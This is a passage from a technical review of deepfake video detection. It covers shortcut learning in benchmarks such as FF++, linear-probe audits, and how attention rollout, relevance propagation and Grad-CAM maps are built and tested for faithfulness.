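A modern image encoder can fit the FF++ training set with very small changes to its weights. Yermakov's group showed this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that leaves each weight matrix W frozen and adds a correction built from a few vectors. At rank one, the lowest possible, the correction uses only two vectors, a and b:

W′ = W + baᵀ

For a token x, the new matrix gives Wx + b(aᵀx). The term aᵀx is a weighted sum of the token's entries, and it sets how much of the fixed vector b the layer adds to its usual output. A matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 has about a million entries, and its rank-one correction has 2,048. CLIP's large encoder has 24 layers with six matrices in each, some larger than this, so the corrections add roughly 440,000 trainable numbers. That is about 0.15 per cent of the encoder, but four times what GenD trains.

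With rank-one LoRA, the training AUC reached 99.99 per cent within two passes through the training set, and within one in the predecessor's experiments. The GenD training set contains about 115,000 frames, but they come from only 3,600 videos, and 32 frames from one video are nearly identical. The number of independent examples is therefore much closer to 3,600, and only 720 of those videos are real.

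Such a fit is weak evidence of what the network has learned. Yermakov's group report that both LoRA and full training of all the weights overfitted rapidly, with no gain in validation score after the first epoch. On 13 other datasets, the network trained with LoRA averaged 91.9, close to the 92.1 of GenD's own recipe in the same comparison, whereas the fully trained network scored near chance. The LoRA network may have learned what was useful during the first epoch, before it began to memorise. A developer looking only at training scores could not have told the good detector from the one that was barely better than guessing.

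A network that scores 98 per cent on the test set must have learned features that separate real from fake in videos it was not trained on. If it had only memorised its 3,600 training videos, it would do no better than chance on new ones. Ample capacity therefore cannot explain high test scores by itself. Capacity lets the network learn almost any such feature, and training favours whichever one reduces the error fastest.

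### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that separates real from fake in one dataset but is not a trace of manipulation. *RobustSora* (2025) lists compression, lighting and colour among the shortcuts found in face-forgery detection, and investigates another, the watermarks that some video generators embed in their output. A detector that has learned to find the watermark will fail on any generator that does not add one.

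*Déjà VAE* (2026), a study of generated still images, found that image size is an even cruder shortcut in Chameleon, a widely used benchmark that its makers intended as a hard test on images from the internet. *When Stillness Looks Fake* investigates whether detectors give genuine people higher fake-scores while they are not speaking, because their mouths move less. *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (2026), by Gu, Shao and colleagues, found that detectors that take in several frames at once also tend to rely on low-level statistics of how pixel values vary over time.

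The background and the person's identity are the most studied shortcuts, because almost any face dataset can contain them. If every real training video shows one group of people in one set of rooms, and every fake shows other people in other rooms, a network can reach a perfect training score by memorising the faces and rooms. Cropping to the face does not prevent this, because the crop keeps some of the background, and the room's lighting and the camera's quality also affect how the face looks.

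### Training with and without the source video

Yermakov's group measured the effect of removing the background as a clue. They drew 20 paired and 20 unpaired training sets from the FF++ training set. All 40 sets used the same real videos and differed only in their fakes, which were equal in number across the two conditions. In a paired set, every fake was made from one of the real videos in the set, so each background appeared under both labels. In an unpaired set, none of the fakes were made from the real videos in the set.

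With Perception Encoder, the unpaired models reached high training scores sooner than the paired models, which overfitted more slowly. The unpaired models also scored lower on the custom validation set, which contained videos from other datasets, and their validation scores declined as training went on. The same pattern appeared with CLIP as the encoder, and when the group drew 15 paired and 15 unpaired sets from Celeb-DF v2 and 6 of each from FakeAVCeleb.

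The gap also appeared on the 14 test datasets, where the paired models averaged 90.0 and the unpaired ones 85.3. Pairing helped on all 14, but the gains varied widely. They were 10.5 points on Celeb-DF v2 and 9.3 on the first version of DeepSpeak, but only 0.7 on DFDC and 0.6 on UADFV, a small early dataset where both paired and unpaired models scored above 97. The paired average is close to the 91.4 that the same encoder reached with all of FF++.

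The fakes in the unpaired sets came from videos outside the real part, so these sets covered more source videos, and more variety usually helps a network generalise. Networks trained on them still did worse, which strengthens the case for shortcut learning, the explanation Yermakov's group prefers. The experiment cannot show which shortcut the networks used, because pairing equalises the background, the camera, the lighting, the compression history and much of the person's appearance all at once.

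Recognising backgrounds does not explain the scores of 98 and 99 on FF++. The full FF++ training set pairs all 720 source videos with their fakes, and the test set is paired in the same way. A network that recognised only backgrounds would give a test video and its fakes the same score, for an AUC of about 50. The FF++ results must therefore depend on something that changes when a program alters the face.

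### Recognising the person

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Implicit Identity Leakage* that face swapping produces faces that match neither of the two people involved, so the fakes form a population of "identities" distinct from the real ones. A network could learn the boundary between the two populations in FF++ and then apply it to other datasets, where it does not hold.

They first checked whether detectors learn identity. They trained five image networks on FF++ with only real and fake labels, froze them, and trained a linear classifier on their features to identify the person in each image. The classifier succeeded to varying degrees on FF++, Celeb-DF and a face-recognition dataset.

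Their second experiment estimated how much identity contributes to the decision. A nose or an eye alone seldom identifies a person, so they looked for the part of the output that depends on the combination of regions. They divided each face into a 16 by 16 grid and computed

I = [f(all) − f(none)] − Σ [f(i) − f(none)]

Here f(all) is the network's output for the whole face, f(none) is its output with every cell blanked out, and f(i) is its output with only cell i visible. The sum runs over all the cells. If the whole face raises the output by 5 and the cells shown one at a time raise it by a total of 2, the remaining 3 come from the cells in combination.

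Dong's group then used I alone as the fake-score. This gave AUCs between 81.5 and 99.6 on FF++, depending on the network, but between 44.4 and 49.5 on Celeb-DF with the same networks. They conclude that identity helps on the familiar dataset and misleads on the unfamiliar one.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second, since most of the Celeb-DF values are close enough to 50 to suggest that the signal was useless there, not harmful. Calling I a measure of identity is also questionable, because it includes everything that depends on more than one cell, such as a mismatch between the skin of a pasted face and the skin of the neck. A transformer compares regions, so a detector based on one should have a large I even if it ignores identity.

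In *SELFI*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea more directly by freezing a face-recognition network that had never trained on deepfakes and training a small classifier on its output to separate real from fake. When trained and tested on the same FF++ method, the classifier reached an AUC of up to 84.6 on the face swaps, 82.6 on Face2Face and 60.8 on NeuralTextures. A classifier trained on one of the face swaps still scored 74.5 on another method, whereas the one trained on Face2Face fell to 52.3 on DeepFakes.

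A classifier that uses only a face recogniser's output can score well above chance on FF++, though far below 98. That score probably overstates how much identity contributes. Face2Face changes a person's expression but not their identity, so a classifier that used only identity should have failed on it. The recogniser's output must also contain traces of how the software rendered the face.

### When real and fake videos show different people

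Identity, or something closely tied to it, has a much larger effect when a dataset's fakes are not made from its real videos. In *FairTalking-Bench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a talking-face dataset of this kind. Its 2,964 real videos come from three existing collections. Eight programs that animate a still photograph to match a speech recording produced its 23,712 fakes. The photographs come from a public set of portraits and show people who are not in the real videos. No person appears in both the training and the test set.

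Four detectors trained on part of this dataset scored almost perfectly on its test set. They were TALL (the transformer that tiles four frames into one picture), Forensics Adapter, Xception (an older convolutional network) and FTCN (which combines convolution with a transformer). Wu's group then tested them on new fakes made by animating a frame from a real video with that video's sound, so each fake showed the same person as the real video. The group repeated the test with 378 videos it recorded with 126 volunteers, and 3,024 fakes made from those videos.

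| Detector | AUC, different people | AUC, same people | AUC, same people, new recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 99.98 | 46.24 | 45.36 |
| FTCN | 99.54 | 42.20 | 37.78 |
| TALL | 99.92 | 46.44 | 45.92 |
| Forensics Adapter | 99.99 | 54.54 | 50.19 |

All four fell to around chance. Some values are well below 50, which means the fakes tended to get lower fake-scores than the genuine recordings.

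Since the two tests differ in several ways, Wu's group also ran a controlled comparison. They kept the real videos, the speech recordings and the eight programs the same, and changed only the pictures that the programs animated. All four detectors scored at least 97.97 when the pictures were portraits of other people, but between 42 and 55 when they were frames from the real videos. The same software made the fakes in both cases, so the detectors cannot have relied mainly on traces of the software.

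It is less certain whether the detectors relied on identity. The portraits are high-resolution photographs, while the frames come from compressed online video. An animated photograph may keep its sharpness, colour and pose, so the detectors may have learned to recognise studio-like portraits instead of particular faces. Wu's group found that animating frames from the real videos instead of portraits brought the fakes' faces statistically much closer to real ones and hardly changed the backgrounds, so the clue was probably in the face. But the group notes that this measure mixes identity with appearance, pose and image quality.

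They also checked whether Xception had merely learned to recognise the source of the real videos, by training it with real videos from one of the three collections and testing it with those from another. It was still right 97.0 to 98.6 per cent of the time. This rules out a shortcut that depends on one collection of real videos, but not one based on something all the fakes share, since every fake in the dataset was made from a portrait in the same set.

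This is an extreme case compared with FF++. It shows that a transformer designed to compare frames can score 99.9 without learning much about forgery if the dataset contains something easier to learn. Readers of such a score should check whether the test includes the source video of each fake.

### How far a linear probe gets

Another way to judge a benchmark is to see how well a network can do on it without being trained to detect deepfakes. A linear probe keeps a pretrained network's weights fixed and trains only a linear classifier on its outputs. The classifier compares a learned weighted sum of those outputs with a threshold, so it can use only distinctions already present in the network's features in a simple form.

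Pagon and colleagues ran such an audit on two of the benchmarks described earlier. For fully generated video, they used AIGVDBench and V-JEPA2, a large video encoder from Meta trained on ordinary video without labels. They fed it eight frames from each clip. For each layer, they averaged all the tokens into one vector and fitted a probe on real videos and the output of a single generator, Open-Sora. The best probe, on layer 22, had an average AUC of 88.5 across all the generators. Effort, the best specialised detector in the benchmark's published results, scored 89.8. TimeSformer, which applies attention over space and time, scored 83.3.

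For face deepfakes, Pagon's group trained DINOv3 probes on Celeb-DF v2 and tested them on Celeb-DF++. The best probe scored 79.7, while Effort scored 83.0 and the other listed detectors scored between 67.5 and 72.3.

They conclude that both benchmarks largely measure general image and video understanding, and that a high score is weak evidence of forensic skill. If a probe scores almost as well as a detector, the detector may be using the same generic differences.

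They also looked at why some generators were easier than others. AIGVDBench scores ranged from 63.0 for one called Wan to 100 for Open-Sora, which had supplied the training fakes. For each generator, Pagon's group treated the feature vectors as a bell-shaped cloud and measured its Fréchet distance from the training videos. In one dimension this distance is

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each cloud. They subtracted the distance to the training fakes from the distance to the real training videos. A large positive result means that a generator's output resembles the training fakes more than the real videos.

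This margin predicted the AUC well on AIGVDBench, where the highest rank correlation in any layer was 0.94 (1 would mean identical rankings), and less well on Celeb-DF++, where the highest was 0.73. In the layer where the Celeb-DF++ probe worked best, the correlation was only 0.27. Still, the AIGVDBench result suggests that many of that benchmark's "unseen" generators are easy to detect because they resemble the one in the training set. Overlap between training and test data can thus raise scores even when the test generators are left out of training.

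The audit also has weaknesses. Pagon's group compared layers by their test scores and reported the best, which inflates the probe's result. The choice of layer matters a great deal on Celeb-DF++, where the score fell from 79.7 at layer 6 to 48.3 at layer 11. All the real videos in AIGVDBench also come from one collection, so a probe may do well partly by learning to recognise that collection.

General-purpose encoders may also have some forensic skill without being trained for it. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, fitted linear probes to detect generated still images and compared successive versions of the same encoders. On four collections of images from the internet, accuracy was 63.6 per cent with DINOv2 and 94.0 per cent with DINOv3. They suggest that newer encoders learned to tell generated images from real ones, without labels, because their web training data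 already contained many generated images. They did not train encoders with and without such images, so this remains an inference. The four collections also include Chameleon, which has a size shortcut.

### Why tuning still makes a difference

Yermakov's group got a very different result from the same kind of probe. As a baseline for GenD, they froze CLIP and trained only a linear classifier on FF++. This baseline averaged 76.0 over the 14 test datasets, against 91.2 for the finished detector, and nearly all of the gain came from tuning the normalisation layers. The other two encoders gained even more.

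The table compares these results with the audit. An AUC of 50 is chance level, so the last column divides the probe's margin above 50 by the detector's.

| Training data → test data | Encoder for the probe | Probe | Detector | Probe's share of the margin above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGVDBench, one generator → all generators | V-JEPA2 | 88.5 | 89.8 (Effort) | 97% |
| Celeb-DF v2 → Celeb-DF++ | DINOv3 | 79.7 | 83.0 (Effort) | 90% |
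| FF++ → 14 datasets | CLIP | 76.0 | 91.2 (GenD) | 63% |
| FF++ → 14 datasets | DINOv3 | 74.9 | 91.6 (GenD) | 60% |
| FF++ → 14 datasets | Perception Encoder | 70.7 | 91.4 (GenD) | 50% |

The two findings are compatible because the probes were used on different kinds of fakes. In AIGVDBench the whole frame is synthetic, so the difference is present everywhere and remains when a layer's tokens are averaged. Most of the fakes in the 14 datasets are real videos with an altered face, where the evidence may be confined to a seam or a mouth. Zhou's group found the same contrast in still images. Their probes did very well on wholly generated pictures and poorly on pictures with local edits. The probes also missed photographs that had been passed through an image generator's autoencoder, which leaves the content unchanged and adds only fine traces. The probes evidently depend more on what a generator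 depicts than on such traces.

Scores also depend on how closely the training data resembles the test data. Pagon's group trained its face probe on interviews from the same set that supplies the real test videos. Yermakov's group trained its probes on FF++, so the people, cameras and compression in the test videos were new. Both groups tested a DINOv3 probe on Celeb-DF++, which scored 79.7 after training on Celeb-DF v2 and 68.3 after training on FF++. The training data does not explain the whole gap, because Pagon's group could pick the best layer and averaged its tokens, while Yermakov's used only the final classification token.

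GenD beat Effort's 83.0 on Celeb-DF++, scoring between 83.5 and 89.5 depending on the encoder, without having trained on the Celeb-DF interviews. A probe that comes close to the best detector in a list may only show that the detectors in the list are weak.

The audit is therefore good evidence that a detector can score well on AIGVDBench with little forensic skill, but weaker evidence about face deepfakes. GenD's gain over its baseline is evidence that tuning an encoder on FF++ teaches it something about altered faces that carries over to other footage, because a shortcut specific to FF++ would be unlikely to help on 14 other datasets. GenD changes only 0.03 per cent of the parameters, so most of what it needs must already be in the encoder, in a form that a linear classifier on the final output cannot use.

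## Making maps of where and when the detector looks

A detector might give a video a fake-score of 0.97 because it found a seam along the jaw or because it recognised the sharpness of a studio portrait, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. A relevance map is meant to distinguish these cases. It gives each patch, or each patch in each frame, a value for how much it contributed to the output, and displays the values as colours over the face. There are several ways to compute these values, and they can produce different maps for the same network and video.

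### Attention weights from one layer

The simplest map uses attention weights that the network has already computed. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, and in each head the classification token has one weight for every patch. Averaging the last layer's weights over the heads gives one value for each of the 196 patches in a face crop.

*Exploring Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Deepfake Detection* (2024) used maps of this kind on a detector made by partly retraining DINOv2. The attention weights were highest on the forehead, eyes, nose and mouth, even for fakes from programs that were not in the training data. The original DINOv2 did not show this pattern, so the retraining must have produced it. The detector missed fakes in which Repaint-LDM had changed the hair, and the researchers attribute this to low attention on the hair. That explanation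 is plausible, but attention weights are weak evidence for it.

An attention weight only sets how much of a patch's value vector the classification token takes in. If that vector is close to zero, even a weight of 0.5 adds almost nothing, so a token can get high attention without mattering for the final class, as *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) points out. Also, by the last layer a token no longer represents only its own patch, because every earlier layer has mixed in information from elsewhere. The token at the ear may mostly hold information about the jaw, but the map would still highlight the ear.

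Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how misleading this can be. They used a six-layer text transformer that predicts with 96 per cent accuracy whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn, recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, and compared these changes with the classification token's attention weights. The table gives the average rank correlation at each layer for the raw weights and for attention rollout, their proposed correction.

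| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Raw weights did well only in the first layer, where each token still stands for its own word.

### Attention rollout

Rollout follows the mixing back to the input. It also allows for the residual connection, which carries each token past the attention step unchanged and adds it to the result. For each layer, rollout averages the weights over the heads to get a matrix A, and then averages that with the identity matrix I:

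Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

It then multiplies these matrices together, with the last layer on the left.

Take a network with two layers and only two tokens, one for a cheek patch and one for a jaw patch. The layer weights are

A₁ = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.4, 0.6]] and A₂ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.1, 0.9]]

The top row belongs to the cheek token. Averaging with the identity gives

Â₁ = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]] and Â₂ = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.05, 0.95]]

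The top row of Â₂Â₁ is then

- cheek: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.725
- jaw: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.275

The last layer alone gives 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying A₂ by A₁ without the identity would give 0.6 and 0.4, so the first layer's mixing causes a little under half of the shift and the residual connection causes the rest.

In a real detector, the map shows the classification token's row of attention values. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) describes the usual way to turn this row into an image. The software arranges the 196 patch values in a 14 by 14 grid, smoothly enlarges the grid to 224 by 224 pixels, and rescales the values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

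The last two steps can both mislead. The smooth enlargement makes the map look precise to the pixel, but each value covers a square 16 pixels wide, about a tenth of the face's width. The rescaling also guarantees a bright spot, because a map with patch values from 0.0050 to 0.0052 gets the same range of colours as one with values from 0.001 to 0.05.

Rollout also leaves out the normalisation and feed-forward steps, which *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) lists among the parts that transform the tokens further. It assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, though in a real layer either one may be much larger. Rollout's good correlations did not carry over to a second text model, which judged whether film reviews were positive. Abnar and Zuidema compared attention in that model with another measure of importance, the gradient of the output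 with respect to each word, and found a correlation of 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention.

Rollout's most serious problem for a detector is that it produces the same map for an input whichever class the user wants explained, so a patch that pushed the score towards "real" can be as bright as one that pushed it towards "fake".

### Relevance propagation and what the gradient adds

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, instead assign a relevance of 1 to the chosen output class and pass it backwards through every layer. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit, they get three quarters and one quarter of its relevance.

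Residual connections make this difficult because they add two numbers that may have opposite signs. If the contributions are 100 and −99, their sum is 1, and dividing a relevance of 1 proportionally gives 100 and −99, which add up correctly but are useless individually. Chefer's group therefore rescales the relevance on the two branches so that neither exceeds the amount that came in.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, simplified the procedure by using attention weights in place of most of the backward relevance calculation. For each layer they compute

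Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here ∇A is the gradient, which records how much the output for the chosen class would rise if each attention weight rose slightly. The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, and ⁺ replaces negative results with zero. The relevance matrix R starts as the identity, and each layer in turn updates it:

R ← R + ĀR

The same two-token network shows what the gradient changes. Suppose it has one head and its classifier uses the final cheek token. If every gradient were 1, the update rule would give the cheek 2.9 and the jaw 1.1, or 72.5 and 27.5 per cent, exactly as in rollout. Now suppose that taking in more of the jaw token in the second layer would lower the fake-score, giving that attention weight a gradient of −1. The rule sets that weight to zero, and the values become 2.7 for the cheek and 0.3 for the jaw, or 90 and 10 per cent.

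Explaining "real" instead reverses all the signs, because the two probabilities add up to one, so whatever raises one lowers the other. The values become 1 and 0.5, and the jaw's share rises to a third, even though the video and the attention weights are the same.

A map for "fake" made this way shows no evidence for "real", because the method sets negative values to zero. Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, keep those values and colour them separately, so a viewer could see in one map, for example, that the jaw counts towards "fake" and the forehead towards "real". They warn that a negative value describes the effect of a tiny change, not what would happen if the patch were absent.

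Su and Luo also tested how well such maps find objects in ordinary photographs by measuring the overlap between the map's bright area and the object, where 1 is a perfect match. On ImageNet, where they explained one class per picture, rollout scored 0.36 and the 2020 relevance method 0.20. On VOC, whose scenes contain several kinds of object, rollout fell to 0.07 while relevance propagation scored 0.17. We would expect rollout to drop, because its map cannot depend on the class. Both VOC scores are low, though, and finding a whole object is a different task from finding the few patches that determined a fake-score.

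### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is older than vision transformers and weights a network's features instead of its attention. Each entry k of a token measures the strength of some feature at that patch. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the chosen output with respect to that entry and averages it over all patches, which gives a weight αₖ. The value of the map at patch p is

M(p) = max(0, Σ αₖxₖ(p))

where xₖ(p) is the strength of feature k at that patch. Suppose there are two features, with weights of 2 and −1. A jaw patch with strengths of 0.6 and 0.1 gets 1.1. A forehead patch with strengths of 0.3 and 0.9 comes out at −0.3, which the formula replaces with 0.

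Like the gradient-weighted method, this method depends on the class. Chefer and colleagues call its result coarse because it comes from the deepest layers, where many networks have few positions left. A plain vision transformer keeps its 14 by 14 grid throughout, but Swin, the network in TALL, ends with a 7 by 7 grid. TALL tiles frames two by two, so a map from that stage has only three and a half cells across each face. Rollout is hard to use there instead, because Swin's layers have different numbers of tokens and one cannot simply multiply their attention matrices.

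Choosing the wrong layer can also make a Grad-CAM map blank. This happens in GenD with the patch tokens from the last layer. The classifier uses only the classification token, so those patch tokens don't affect the score and their gradients are zero. The developer has to use the tokens from before the last attention step, or apply Grad-CAM to the heads of the last attention layer, as Chefer and colleagues did for their comparison.

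*Latent Spatiotemporal Adaptation for Generalized Face Forgery Video Detection* (2023) presents Grad-CAM maps that are bright at the forehead boundary for FF++ fakes and around the eyes and mouth for Celeb-DF fakes. On real faces, the colour spreads over the whole face. The researchers attribute the difference between the datasets to the traces that different forgery methods leave. But the maps do not link either pattern to a manipulation type, because the datasets also differ in footage and FF++ contains both face swaps and reenactment.

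Processing can make a map look more decisive than it is. *A Hybrid Deep Learning and Forensic Approach for Robust Deepfake Detection* (2025) keeps only the top 20 per cent of activation in its heatmaps, and in its example of a fake, the highlights fall on the mouth and eyes. A cut-off set relative to each image's own values highlights part of every face, real or fake.

### Separate maps for space and time

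A map made from joint attention can have one value for every patch in every frame, but it can't show whether a patch mattered because of its appearance or because it changed. Factorised attention stores spatial and temporal weights in separate matrices, so one can make a map from each set. For 16 frames of 196 patches each, every spatial step has a 196 by 196 matrix for each frame, and every temporal step has a 16 by 16 matrix for each patch position.

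*VidTr* (2021) used rollout to map attention in a transformer that recognises actions in video. Spatial attention picked out informative regions, and temporal attention skipped redundant frames. In the early layers, temporal attention did not single out meaningful moments. The researchers attribute this to the network needing spatial information before it can identify which moments matter.

Zhao and colleagues use relevance propagation to make two maps for the deepfake detector ISTVT, one of the regions that distinguish real from fake within frames and one for the temporal dimension. ISTVT's self-subtract step is meant to bring out inconsistency between frames, so the temporal map should mark places where a change mattered. If the mouth in a lip-sync fake looks normal in every frame but the lips move jerkily, the mouth should be dark in the spatial map and bright in the temporal one. Brightness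 along the forehead could mark the seam of a face swap, but it would be hard to explain as a trace of forgery in a NeuralTextures fake, which alters only the mouth region.

The spatial and temporal maps show two separate operations in the network, but each map may reflect a mix of spatial and temporal evidence. In TimeSformer-style networks the temporal step comes first, so even in the first layer the spatial step works on tokens that already contain information from other frames. For example, a jaw patch can be bright in the spatial map of frame 8 because its token has picked up a flicker from frame 7.

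*Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) uses two networks and makes a separate map for each. An Xception network processes the images, and the other network processes optical flow (the estimated movement of each pixel between frames). This keeps image evidence separate from motion evidence, but the maps explain two detectors instead of one.

### Training the detector to locate the seam

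All of these methods work on a network that has already been trained. Nguyen and colleagues instead train FakeSTormer's two extra branches to find blending traces, using pseudo-fakes in which they know where the seam is.

In the supplement to *Vulnerability Aware Spatio Temporal Learning* (2025), Nguyen's group defines the temporal branch's target as the absolute value of the change in blending from the previous frame, so a rise and a fall of the same size count equally. The first frame has no predecessor, so its target is 0. The group then standardises the targets to keep training stable.

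The temporal branch outputs a value for every patch in every frame, so its output is already a map and needs no rollout or gradients. Developers can also check this map's accuracy by making new pseudo-fakes from videos outside the training set and measuring how far the predicted positions are from the true ones. They can't check a rollout map this way because no one knows how much each patch truly contributes to a network's output. Su and Luo call this lack of ground truth a central challenge for the field.

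The spatial branch is less informative. It produces a single number per frame, which cannot show where the seam is. That number is also a weak guide to when a clip was altered. Every frame of a pseudo-fake contains the blend, so the branch is not trained to pick out a two-second altered passage in an otherwise genuine clip.

A map from either branch also differs from a relevance map because it does not show which parts of the video contributed to the fake-score. The branches share layers with the classifier but do not produce the score, so the temporal branch could mark a seam correctly while the classifier responds to something else. The branches still influence the classifier indirectly, by changing what the shared layers learn. Adding both branches and blanking patches raised the average AUC over six datasets from 85.1 to 87.8.

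Nguyen's group made its published heatmaps using Grad-CAM for the temporal branch and the attention weights of the spatial tokens in the last layer for the spatial branch, not the branch outputs. The bright areas are few and small, and they differ between real and fake videos from datasets the detector was not trained on. But the heatmaps have the weaknesses of these methods, including the problem with raw attention from one layer.

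In *Extracting Local Information from Global Representations for Interpretable Deepfake Detection*, Soltandoost, Plesh and colleagues build the explanation into the detector in another way, by naming a facial region instead of producing a heatmap. They start from a trained detector that summarises each face as one vector. They make many copies of each picture, changing only the nose, for instance its colour or sharpness, and find the directions in which the vector varies most. They do the same for the eyes and the mouth. A separate classifier then scores the face along each set of directions, and the region with the highest fake-score counts as the main contributor.

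This method performed about as well as the detector it extends, and a label such as "mouth" is easier to put in a report than a heatmap. But the method must choose between the eyes, nose and mouth, even when the flaw in a face swap is at the jaw.

### Reading a pair of maps

Suppose a detector with factorised attention gives a fake-score of 0.94 to 16 frames of a face-swapped clip of a man talking. Relevance propagation for the class "fake" produces a spatial map and a temporal map. Both maps are bright along the jaw. The mouth is bright only in the temporal map, and one patch of wall is bright in the spatial map.

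Attention on the jaw fits a face swap well, because many swaps end at the chin and cheeks. The spatial map could be marking the seam, and the temporal map its movement from frame to frame. But the jaw may also be the sharpest edge in the crop, especially above a dark collar. Crop jitter changes patches on a sharp edge much more than patches of smooth skin, in both real and fake videos. With patches 16 pixels wide, the map may not separate the jaw from the collar.

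The bright mouth on the map could mean that the forgery software drew the teeth a little differently in each frame. It does not show that the clip is a lip-sync fake, because a face swap replaces the mouth too. The mouth might also be bright only because the person is speaking. It moves more than the rest of a talking face, and the detector may have learned how much mouths usually move in its real training videos without learning anything about how forged lips move.

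Attention on a patch of wall is a warning sign that the detector may have learned something about rooms or cameras, like the models that Yermakov and colleagues trained on unpaired videos. But the detector could also be comparing the noise in the face with the noise in its surroundings, which would require it to look at some of the background.

A map with a dark background would not have shown that the detector was reliable either. In the talking-face experiment of Wu and colleagues, the misleading clue was probably in the face itself, where identity, sharpness and pose are all visible. A detector relying on such a clue could produce a map with bright cheeks and a dark wall, just like one that had found real signs of manipulation. The map shows only where the evidence was, so the viewer has to infer what it was.

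Maps are safer to interpret when they are compared with genuine footage. *CUPID* (2026) presents a detector that checks videos of a particular person against genuine recordings of them and maps where the face deviates from that reference. The paper stresses that the difference between the person's real and fake videos matters, not how bright a region is on its own.

If the original of the swapped clip is available, the analyst can make the same two maps for it, again for the class "fake", and display all four on a shared colour scale. If the jaw is just as bright in the original, it is a place this detector always uses. If the jaw is bright only in the fake, the swap probably caused the difference, but finding out whether the 0.94 depends on those patches takes an experiment on the detector.

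## Testing whether a map explains the decision

If a map highlights the jaw in a video with a fake-score of 0.94, an analyst can cover the jaw and run the detector again. If the score drops to 0.3, it depended on something in those patches. If it stays at 0.93, the map was misleading. A map is faithful if it marks what the detector's output depends on, and plausible if it marks what a person would expect it to mark.

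Many papers on deepfake detectors show only that their maps are plausible. *An Explainable FFT-Based Spatial-Frequency Fusion Framework for Deepfake Detection* (2026) sets out to check for shortcuts with Grad-CAM and with LIME, which alters regions of the face and measures how the output changes. Its evidence is that the highlights fall on facial areas where manipulation often leaves flaws. A detector that had learned a shortcut within the face could pass the same check.

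### The removal test

The usual test of faithfulness extends the jaw experiment to the whole picture. In the version that Su and Luo used on general image transformers, the tester

1. ranks the 196 patches by their value on the map,
2. sets the most important patch to zero and runs the network again, then removes the second as well, and so on until the picture is blank,
3. starts again with the full picture and removes the least important patches first,
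4. plots the network's performance against the number of patches removed, and subtracts the area under the first curve from the area under the second.

With a faithful map, performance collapses early in the first run and holds up for a long time in the second. Suppose a face has only four patches and the map ranks them jaw, mouth, cheek, wall. Removing them in that order takes the fake-score from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In reverse order it goes from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The areas are 0.375 and 0.675, so the map scores 0.30. The same map turned upside down would score −0.30, and random maps would average zero. (These areas have nothing to do with the AUC that measures detection.)

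The table lists Su and Luo's faithfulness scores alongside the overlap between each map and the object in the photograph. BiCAM is their own method, which keeps negative values.

| Method | Overlap with object, ImageNet | Faithfulness, ImageNet | Faithfulness, two-class VOC task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.36 | 0.269 | 0.148 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.20 | 0.340 | 0.403 |
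| BiCAM | 0.54 | 0.382 | 0.463 |

On ImageNet, rollout covers the object better than relevance propagation but is less faithful, so someone choosing between them by eye would probably pick the less faithful method. Rollout's low score on the two-class task comes mainly from the first run. The area under the curve for that run was 0.71 for rollout and 0.52 for relevance propagation, so the network kept working longer after losing the patches rollout ranked highest. That fits rollout's inability to tell evidence for one class from evidence for another.

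When Su and Luo tuned BiCAM, they also found that a map can become more faithful while matching the object less closely. Smoothing the attention weights more strongly raised faithfulness on VOC from 0.463 to 0.490 but cut the map's overlap with the object from 0.37 to 0.21. They kept the weaker smoothing.

### Masked faces are unlike the training data

A network trained on whole faces has never seen one partly covered by black squares. If its output changes when the squares are added, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar image, and the test cannot separate the two. Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025), in *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, raise this objection to blacking out, blurring and adding noise. Black squares are especially a problem for deepfake detectors because they have sharp edges, and many of these detectors look for edges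 that don't belong in a face, so masking could add evidence of forgery while it removes some.

According to *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues, 2024), Gowrisankar and Thing tried zeroing, random values and blurring on deepfake detectors, and found that these changes could even increase detection accuracy.

The choice of filling can also reverse a result. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested classifiers that find defects on semiconductor wafers. When they filled the removed areas with zeros, rollout on a small vision transformer had an area of 0.211 under the most-important-first curve (lower is better), while Grad-CAM on three other networks, including a Swin transformer, had areas between 0.432 and 0.525. When they blurred the removed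 areas instead, the order of the networks reversed. They conclude that a faithfulness score applies to a specific combination of network, map method and filling, and that a report should state all three.

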